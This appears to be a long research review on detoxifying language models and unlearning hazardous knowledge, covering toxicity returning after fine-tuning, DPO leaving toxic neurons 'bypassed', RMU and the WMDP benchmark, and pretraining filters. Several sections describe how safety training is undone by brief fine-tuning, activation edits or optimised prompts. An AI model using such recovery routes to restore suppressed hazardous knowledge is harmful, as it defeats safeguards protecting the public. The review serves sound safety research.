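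They then gave each model 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 severely toxic prompts from the same source, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely token, and a hate-speech classifier scored the results. The figures are therefore not comparable with rates measured over 25 randomly sampled continuations per prompt.

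| Model | Toxic outputs before the developer's chat training | After chat training | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Training on harmless data raised toxicity well above the chat model's level in five of the six models, in some cases undoing much or all of the earlier reduction. Gemma-2B changed most, with its toxicity rate rising from 1.5% to 14.6% on severely toxic prompts and from 0.5% to 3.7% on the random sample. Llama-2-7B showed no clear change, but its chat training had reduced toxicity less.

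Hawkins and colleagues suggested two possible explanations. The model might forget its chat training, in which case its toxicity should return to the level before that training. Or it might pick up the habits of the new text, in which case different models trained on the same text should end up with similar rates. The table fits the second explanation somewhat better. The six chat models' toxicity rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, but after training on Dolly they ranged only from 5.8% to 8.8%. Gemma-2B finished well above its level before chat training, and Llama-2-7B finished well below. Six models and one dataset are too few to settle the question, and both explanations could be partly right.

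The same study tested models that members of the public had fine-tuned and shared online. An "uncensored" Llama-2-7B produced toxic text for 10.0% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the official chat model. The rate for a version of Gemma-2-2B altered to refuse less often was 0.8%, barely above the official model's 0.6%. In a customer-support version of Gemma-2B, the rate rose from 1.1% to 2.4%, while versions of Llama-3.1-8B adapted to German and Chinese showed no clear overall change. None of the shared models came with safety test results, so a user could not have predicted which ones had become more toxic.

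Training on reasoning can have a similar effect. Kini and colleagues compared chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with versions that developers had trained further to solve problems step by step. They gave the models about 1,200 toxic prompts and used the Perspective API to score only the final answers, not the intermediate reasoning. The table gives expected toxicity, averaged over models, with a neutral instruction and with one that forbade toxic content.

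| Further training | Neutral instruction | Instruction against toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat model) | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Imitation of a stronger reasoning model | 20.3% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning on worked reasoning more than doubled toxicity and made the instruction to avoid it almost useless. Models trained by reinforcement learning became more toxic but still responded to the instruction. Models trained to imitate a stronger model hardly changed. Toxicity rose about as much in a small model trained by reinforcement learning on computer code as in those trained on mathematics, so the subject of the training doesn't seem to be the cause.

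Kini and colleagues linked the problem to how far training had moved each model from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Their figures support this only in part. In a comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models on the toxicity prompts, the divergence was 474 after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, 346 after reinforcement learning and 357 after imitation. Imitation moved the model slightly further than reinforcement learning did but raised toxicity far less on average, so the kind of change must matter as well as its size.

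Toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests are measured separately, but training on harmless data can affect both. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also fine-tuned chat models on Dolly, then tested them on harmful requests without any further attack. Harmfulness scores rose substantially, reaching 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.20 and 0.22 for two Qwen2.5 models. Training intended to do harm needs even less data. Hawkins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small numbers of harmful examples undid the safety training of open models and of GPT-4.

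All of these experiments started from chat models, not from models detoxified by the methods of 2019 to 2022. The nearest evidence for those earlier methods comes from Gehman and colleagues, who trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text and found that it quickly became much more toxic. That copy had never been detoxified, so the result doesn't show whether a detoxified copy would become toxic faster than an untreated one. Researchers later ran that kind of comparison on models meant to have lost hazardous knowledge.

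### Is it a failure to continue abuse with abuse?

One objection to much of this evidence is that a toxic continuation of a toxic prompt can be an accurate prediction rather than a failure. A language model learns to predict text, and a half-sentence full of insults often leads to more insults. Tang and colleagues make the related argument that detoxified text so often strays from the subject because detoxification methods ignore the context, which models are built to follow. In their tests, the continuations closest in meaning to a toxic prompt were also the most toxic.

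Gehman and colleagues' data seem to contradict the objection. In the original human sentences, toxicity in the first half had a slightly negative correlation with toxicity in the second (−0.08), so people who began with something toxic were no more likely to end that way. GPT-2, however, was much more toxic after toxic prompts than after non-toxic ones.

But the way the sentences were chosen probably explains some of that negative correlation. The sample contains far more toxic sentences than ordinary web text, and those with a mild first half lower the correlation because their toxicity comes in the second half. In ordinary web text, toxic openings may well lead to toxic endings more often than mild openings do. GPT-2 learned from such text, so it could have predicted it accurately and still differed from the human-written sentences in this sample.

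Toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts are harder to excuse, except where the original sentence also turned toxic.

A model can also continue toxic prompts coherently without producing toxic text. Tang and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL to find the toxic parts of a prompt, replace them with milder wording and continue from the result. Toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell from 80.5% to 17.0%, and perplexity from 41.3 to 30.4. The objection still partly holds, because the model stays coherent by continuing a different prompt from the one it received.

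The objection is much weaker for chatbots. A chatbot's reply comes from a different speaker, so an insult from the user doesn't call for one in return. Most of the questions that Perez and colleagues used weren't offensive. When Kini and colleagues told models not to write anything toxic, that instruction was also part of the context, so a model that wrote toxic text anyway was not following its context faithfully.

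Whether a toxic continuation is a fault depends on how the model is used. It would be a fault in an email program that suggests the next few words, but it could be the right answer for a researcher studying how online arguments develop. This distinction doesn't affect whether training removed the ability to write abuse, because a model needs that ability to predict abuse accurately.

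## What detoxification left in place inside the model

Further training can make toxic text rarer either by removing a model's ability to write it or by leaving that ability intact but rarely used. It is hard to tell which has happened from the model's behaviour alone, so from 2024 several groups looked inside the models. Most studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer method related to the reward training that researchers tried in 2022.

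For each token a language model processes, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers treat these lists as points in space, where a concept such as toxicity often corresponds roughly to a direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such a direction by learning to separate hidden states, such as those of toxic and non-toxic texts.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

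Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe to detect toxicity from the last layer's hidden states, using Jigsaw's labelled comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then looked for weights inside the model that point in the same direction as the probe.

Each of this model's 24 layers has a block of 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it switches on, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the hidden state x:

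mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

output of the block = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

Suppose neuron i has activation mᵢ and value vector vᵢ, and e_w is the model's vector for word w. Ignoring later layers, the neuron multiplies the word's probability by exp(mᵢ · e_w·vᵢ), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If e_w·vᵢ is 0.5 for some insult, an activation of 4 makes the insult 7.4 times as likely, while an activation of 0.4 makes it only 1.2 times as likely. Training can therefore cancel most of a neuron's effect by lowering its activation, without changing its value vector.

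Lee and colleagues picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. One of them promotes words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical", and another promotes "losers" and "filthy". To confirm that such vectors contribute to toxic output, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from GPT-2's last hidden state while the model continued 1,199 especially difficult prompts. Toxicity fell by a third.

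They then trained the model with DPO, which needs pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one not (y⁻). With π for the model in training and ρ for a frozen copy of the original, the loss is

−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x)/ρ(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/ρ(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the other. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia prompts, with GPT-2 writing the non-toxic continuations and PPLM, the steering method, pushing it to write the toxic ones.

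| Model | Average toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| One toxic vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, toxic neurons made easier to switch on | 0.458 | 23.3 |

DPO more than halved toxicity but barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic ones, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction). The toxic neurons activated less strongly after training because small shifts across many earlier neurons together moved the hidden state away from the regions that activate them.

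Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If that activation is −0.1 and training changes the neuron's value vector by −d, the neuron adds an extra 0.1d to the hidden state. Thousands of these contributions together shift the hidden state, although no single weight changes much.

The nearly unchanged weights are weak evidence on their own that the toxic capabilities remained, because those tiny changes were enough to halve toxicity. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, since a small edit that made a handful of the toxic neurons easier to switch on returned toxicity to its original level without affecting perplexity. Lee and colleagues concluded that the toxic capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". They did not report the same edit on untreated GPT-2. If it would raise that model's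 toxicity well above 0.453, DPO was still giving some protection after the edit, though the vectors survived either way.

The choice of training data may also have exaggerated the role of these vectors. PPLM generated the toxic text using the researchers' own probe as the measure of toxicity, so DPO trained the model to avoid text generated along the same direction they later examined.

### A few neurons or half the network

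In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. Their co-author Andrew Lee led the GPT-2 study. In untreated models, they set selected neurons' activations to their average values after DPO, changed nothing else, and scored the output with Detoxify. If toxicity fell as far as it had under DPO, those neurons would account for the whole effect.

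| Model | Untreated | DPO | 256 most toxic neurons reset | Share of DPO's effect | All neurons that DPO moved away from toxicity reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

Toxic neurons explained at most a quarter of the reduction. The narrower group of neurons that clearly promote toxic words explained 20% of it in GPT-2 and 2% or less in the other three models.

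Most of the effect came from small changes spread across many neurons. A neuron's value vector can point towards toxicity or away from it, and its activation can be positive or negative, which gives four groups. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away. Resetting all four groups matched or nearly matched DPO, but made the models somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences. Together, the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is 52% to 58% of all the neurons in the models. The contributions of the rest rose slightly.

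A further experiment showed that small changes in activations can be enough to reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduces toxicity, without training the model. Toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO.

Yang and colleagues correct the GPT-2 study's explanation of the mechanism but agree that the harmful capabilities survive, describing them as "merely thinly masked". They expect that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could expose these capabilities. They also acknowledge that representing toxicity as one direction may be too simple. When they used three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another.

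Other models may not follow the same pattern. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) found that preference training in Llama-3.2-1B acted mainly through the middle layers and left early and late layers largely unaffected. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six preference-training methods on three families of models and found that the internal changes varied with both the method and the model. Neither study was specifically about toxicity, but their results make it risky to generalise from DPO on GPT-2.

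### What would count as removal

Suppression means that a treated model rarely writes abuse but is still much closer to doing so than a model that never learned it. Removal means that it is no closer. The difference can be expressed as a cost. Let n(M) be the number of training examples needed to bring model M up to some chosen level of toxicity, and let the clean model be one of the same design, pretrained on text without abuse. Then

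suppression: n(treated) is much smaller than n(clean)

removal: n(treated) is about equal to n(clean)

For removal, prompts and edits to the model's internals should also work no better on the treated model than on the clean one.

Probes can show that a detoxified model still represents toxicity, which it needs to do to understand an abusive message, but they can't show that it can readily write one. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used DPO on Gemma-3-1B and cut its share of toxic replies from 23% to between 11% and 15%. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models still told toxic from non-toxic replies with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. They ran each experiment only once.

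Relearning is a better test. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained detoxified models again on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 non-toxic ones. The results with non-toxic examples are easier to interpret. Harmless text can't teach a model to write insults, so if toxicity returns, the ability must have been there already. With toxic examples, some of the returning toxicity could be newly learned, so the comparison with a clean model matters.

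Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' own method, REPO, aims to remove toxic information from the model's hidden states. It trains a small classifier to predict from those states whether each token belongs to a toxic or a non-toxic continuation, and trains the language model to make that prediction impossible. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original's. On the training prompts, average toxicity in the smallest GPT-2 was 0.096 with REPO, 0.139 with negative preference optimization (NPO) and 0.151 with DPO. They report that REPO also withstood relearning and other attacks that defeated existing methods. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers models of at most about 2 billion parameters, and withstanding relearning on 10 or 1,000 examples doesn't rule out toxicity returning after 10,000.

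### CausalDetox and the claim of permanence

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, describe one of their methods as a way to "permanently unlearn toxic behavior". (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who trained models on their own output.) They work on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another:

1. They record each head's output on pairs of sentences with similar meanings, one toxic and one not.
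2. They score each head by its estimated probability of necessity and sufficiency. This is the probability that a text would be toxic if the head carried a certain signal and non-toxic if it didn't.
3. They select the 18 or 36 highest-scoring heads.
4. They fine-tune those heads to raise their scores further, with a penalty to preserve fluency.

Nobody can observe the same text with and without the signal, so the researchers estimate a lower bound from a statistical model that also allows for shared influences such as topic. They don't claim that this fully identifies the causes of toxicity.

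Step 4 is an odd way to unlearn toxicity because it rewards the selected heads for being better indicators of it and does not directly lower the probability of toxic text. Wang and colleagues' plot of one head shows toxic and non-toxic inputs further apart after fine-tuning, whereas REPO is designed to make them indistinguishable. Concentrating toxicity in a few known places doesn't erase it, though it could make later steering more precise, which is another of Wang and colleagues' aims.

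They tested the fine-tuning on LLaMA-3-8B with prompts derived from ToxiGen. The figures are average Detoxify scores:

| Treatment | 18 heads | 36 heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.220 | 0.231 |
| Steering only | 0.238 | 0.183 |
| Both | 0.201 | 0.169 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered toxicity by 12% at best. This drop of 0.030 is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.034 that Wang and colleagues give for the untreated model, so the true effect could be close to zero. In the best configuration, with 36 heads, fine-tuning accounts for only about a quarter of the total reduction, although they say it captures most of the potential gain.

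None of these tests can show that the detoxification is permanent. The main experiments measure toxicity, perplexity and fluency immediately after treatment, without training the model again or searching for prompts that bring the toxicity back. The fine-tuning is permanent only in the sense that it changes the weights, so the model can run without steering. Every method of further training since 2019 has been permanent in this sense, including methods that lost their effect after a little more training.

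### The methods of 2019 to 2022

The internal studies used later training methods, so what follows about the earlier ones is mostly inference.

Reinforcement learning with a toxicity score is the closest match to DPO, which derives from the same objective, including the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, two insults with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other:

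π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = ρ(y₁|x) / ρ(y₂|x)

A perfectly trained model would rarely write either insult, but it would retain everything the original had learned about which was more likely. Real training is less exact, and none of these studies examined Quark or the PPO-trained GPT-2, but their training probably suppressed toxic text without erasing what the models had learned about it.

Continued training on clean text has no such penalty, so its internal effect could differ. Lee and colleagues suspected that the penalty spreads DPO's changes so thinly. They cite a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks without such a penalty produced a "wrapper", a localised change in the late layers that left earlier abilities largely intact. The nearest evidence on toxicity comes from *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024), which reports that supervised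 fine-tuning of Mistral-7B shifted activations away from toxic regions much as DPO did. Both findings suggest that retraining suppressed toxicity in Gehman and colleagues' GPT-2, as does the small rise in the model's perplexity. A relearning test on that model would take little compute, since it has only 124 million parameters.

Training with labels deliberately preserves the model's ability to write toxic text, because it teaches the model to produce such text after the toxic label. The best evidence on training against toxic examples comes from NPO, whose loss is essentially DPO's without the preferred text. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues count NPO among the methods that relearning easily reverses. Prolonged gradient ascent removes the ability to write abuse, but only by ruining the model.

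Toxicity may also be a poor candidate for removal in the strict sense. Insults use ordinary words and grammar, so even a clean model would probably learn to write them from few examples. If so, n(clean) would be small, and a relearning test with toxic examples could not easily distinguish removal from suppression.

### Keeping toxic text out, or putting more in

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes teaching the model about toxicity thoroughly during pretraining, so that later methods have a clear target. This is the opposite of filtering the pretraining text, the obvious alternative if later training mostly hides what pretraining taught.

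Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so concepts must share directions. For concept i with direction vᵢ, they define entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for j ≠ i

If toxicity overlaps heavily with a useful concept inside the model, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages the useful concept. In a toy model with 12 concepts in four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled with the others as researchers added more examples of it.

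They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens from C4, the filtered web collection. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%, and trained each version twice. Probes on the attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate on average with 25% 4chan than with none, and more of the probes were highly accurate.

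The next table compares the clean version with the one with 10% toxic data, which responded best to steering. Toxicity is the Perspective API score out of 100, on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% toxic: ToxiGen | 10% toxic: RTP | 10% toxic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
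| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model pretrained with toxic text started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. Part of its advantage under steering is misleading, because the same steering strength damaged its predictions more. At a similar loss (2.85 against 2.88), it was far less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO result is more convincing, since its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's at almost the same loss. Supervised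 fine-tuning, the closest of these treatments to the methods of 2019 to 2022, gained only about two points, though its data were general instructions rather than text chosen for detoxification.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about equally often on both models (80% and 82%). With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained on some toxic text, but with 200 prompts this gap could be due to chance. The study covers only small models and one extreme source of abuse, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best proportion of toxic text for themselves.

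Some evidence also supports filtering. DeepMind's models pretrained on strictly filtered text were much less toxic, though also less capable. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of the sentences in the small models' training text were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the benefit came from removing toxic content and the harm came from having less text. However, Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

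The better approach depends partly on who will control the model. A company that runs its own model can keep the steering on and benefit from a well-defined direction for toxicity. But if the weights are released, anyone who downloads them can run the model without steering, and it then scores 46 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31 for the clean model.

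## From toxic language to hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Language models learn it from scientific papers, code and web pages, the same way they learn insults. Developers usually protect against misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around this training. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself, and have run into several of the same problems as in detoxification.

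### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public test of whether a model had lost hazardous knowledge. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who added 4chan posts to pretraining text.) The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop.

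The benchmark is a proxy because publishing a list of dangerous facts would be dangerous. Experts instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to, or forms part of hazardous knowledge. They withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive. One model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that it could guide someone through every step of making a weapon.

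Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It fine-tunes a finished model on hazardous text and ordinary text at the same time. Let h(t) be the model's hidden state at token t in one chosen layer, and h₀(t) the same state in a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens of hazardous text

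L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens of ordinary text

Here u is a random direction fixed throughout training, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term replaces the model's internal representation of hazardous text with a large, meaningless signal that later layers can't use. The second preserves its representation of ordinary text. The gradient of the first term with respect to h(t) is proportional to h(t) − c·u, so it falls to zero when the hidden state reaches its target, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

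For the hazardous text, Li and colleagues used biology papers that the benchmark's questions came from, along with passages on hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. They updated the weights of only three layers. They didn't try to make the model unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure it was worth the damage to the model's general abilities.

| Model | Biosecurity: untreated | After RMU | Cybersecurity: untreated | After RMU | MMLU: untreated | After RMU |
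|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the models lost most of their advantage over chance on the hazardous questions. They lost only one or two points on MMLU, the general exam. LLMU, an earlier method based on gradient ascent, did far worse on Zephyr-7B. It reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions only to 59.5%, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy to 44.7% and the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

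### Low scores while the knowledge remained

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU did more than hide the knowledge. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models' hidden states predicted the correct answers only slightly better than chance. An automatic search for prompts quickly extracted the answers to two test questions from the original Yi-34B, but failed to extract them from the unlearned version in over seven hours. But they acknowledged that a method that changes only three layers might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

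Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this possibility on Zephyr-7B. They compared RMU with NPO, a milder variant of gradient ascent, and with DPO, which trained the model to refuse hazardous questions. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy in several ways, some of which changed only the model's activations as it ran and not its weights. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions, except in the last column.

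| Treatment | After treatment | With activations altered | After brief training on unrelated text | MMLU after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

Altering the RMU model's activations restored its original accuracy. This can't have taught the model anything, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The result closely resembles the one from GPT-2, where a small edit to a few neurons restored the toxicity that DPO had suppressed. In both cases, the usual test had shown a large improvement.

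A negative result from probes can evidently mislead too. They detected almost nothing in the hidden states that RMU had scrambled, but the information needed to produce the answers remained elsewhere in the network.

Łucki and colleagues found that some of their methods restored much of the RMU model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without restoring its ability to hold a conversation. They still argued that unlearning should count as a failure if any method can recover substantial accuracy without teaching the model the material again. All three treatments failed by this standard.

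### Recovery after further training

The fourth column of the table gives the results of a relearning test, in which Łucki and colleagues briefly trained the treated models on text unrelated to the hazardous questions. The RMU model regained 92% of its lost accuracy, the DPO model 80% and the NPO model 66%. All three recovered fully after somewhat longer training on unrelated text.

This is stronger evidence of suppression than the rise in chat models' toxicity after training on harmless instructions. That rise could partly be a change of style, but a model can't work out specialised facts about viruses from text that doesn't contain them.

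NPO was the most robust method, which Łucki and colleagues took as a sign that methods related to gradient ascent might remove knowledge more deeply. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore be general damage, since a model that is worse at answering questions will also recover less accuracy on hazardous ones.

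Li and colleagues did not intend RMU to withstand further training. They had in mind a company that keeps its weights private and can apply unlearning just before deploying a model, including after any fine-tuning a customer requests. RMU could still be useful there, though Łucki and colleagues also recovered part of the lost accuracy through the prompt alone. A company that publishes its weights cannot control further training.

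### Damage to neighbouring subjects

RMU kept the models' knowledge of college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered their scores on two other MMLU subjects, virology and computer security. Medical students and network administrators need this introductory material. Li and colleagues said that the method "unlearns too much".

The average score hides this loss, much as average perplexity can hide the loss of a dialect. If MMLU's 57 subjects all had the same number of questions, a drop of 30 percentage points in two of them would lower the overall score by about one point, which is how much Zephyr-7B's score fell. The loss was visible because MMLU scores are reported separately for each subject. Most of the detoxification studies did not break down their results by the subjects and groups that detoxification might have harmed.

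This happened partly because the ordinary text was Wikipedia articles on all kinds of subjects, which give the training program little information about where hazardous virology ends and harmless virology begins. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because text so similar to the hazardous material helped the model relearn it.

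Unlearning harms different people than toxicity filters did. It mostly affects specialists, some of whom work on defence against the same threats. Li and colleagues warned that removing cybersecurity knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggested giving approved users access to the original model, an option that doesn't exist when a harm is built into everyone's copy.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

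Developers can also filter hazardous text out before pretraining, as DeepMind did with toxic text in 2021. Li and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because an attacker could restore the information through fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much fine-tuning this would take, focusing on biology.

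Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms typical of hazardous biology. A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training set.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that seem hazardous.

According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a short account of the same project, the list has about 6,000 terms and the program searched more than 400 million documents. Because only about 8% of the documents went on to the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

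O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged. On questions where the model had to judge each answer separately instead of choosing from a list, the filtered models scored no better than chance, but they showed no clear loss in other subjects.

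Even after O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, the models still had much less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model. The best existing protections lasted less than a tenth as long. One of these was circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model so that its hidden states on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

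These results include a comparison that most of the toxicity research lacked. Removal can be judged against a model that never saw the hazardous papers. That model needed a lot of training to acquire the knowledge, while the models with protections added later needed very little, so those protections had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

### Filters still make mistakes

The difficulty in filtering is distinguishing hazardous text from ordinary science. In the last phase of pretraining, the word list alone flagged 9.4% of documents, while the classifier would have removed only 5.0%. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of the flagged documents as acceptable. Toxicity word lists also flagged acceptable text.

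The evidence that other subjects were unharmed is also incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high school and college questions. They excluded virology and medical genetics from both of their general measures because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. The choice is reasonable, but it leaves out the kind of subject that RMU had damaged most.

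A classifier that scores well isn't guaranteed to filter well. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model given written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

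The large model took too much compute to run on all the pretraining text, so Chen and colleagues used it to double-check what the small model had flagged. This filter failed, and models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because it removes a third of the margin over guessing. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. The reduction is modest, and the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore it.

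These evaluations are also partly circular, as they were with toxicity scores. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from papers collected for the WMDP benchmark, then tested their models on it. Chen and colleagues used the benchmark's questions to generate artificial hazardous documents and to test the filtered models. A model could therefore do badly on WMDP and still know hazardous facts that the benchmark's questions and papers don't cover.

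The benchmark also has weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Small differences near chance are hard to interpret because a model may gain a few points by learning how multiple-choice tests work.

### Where the comparison with toxicity breaks down

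Filtering has worked much better for hazardous biology than for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, one by Maini and colleagues and the experiment with 4chan posts. In both, models trained on filtered text and then fine-tuned for safety were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models from the first study and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist harmful fine-tuning.

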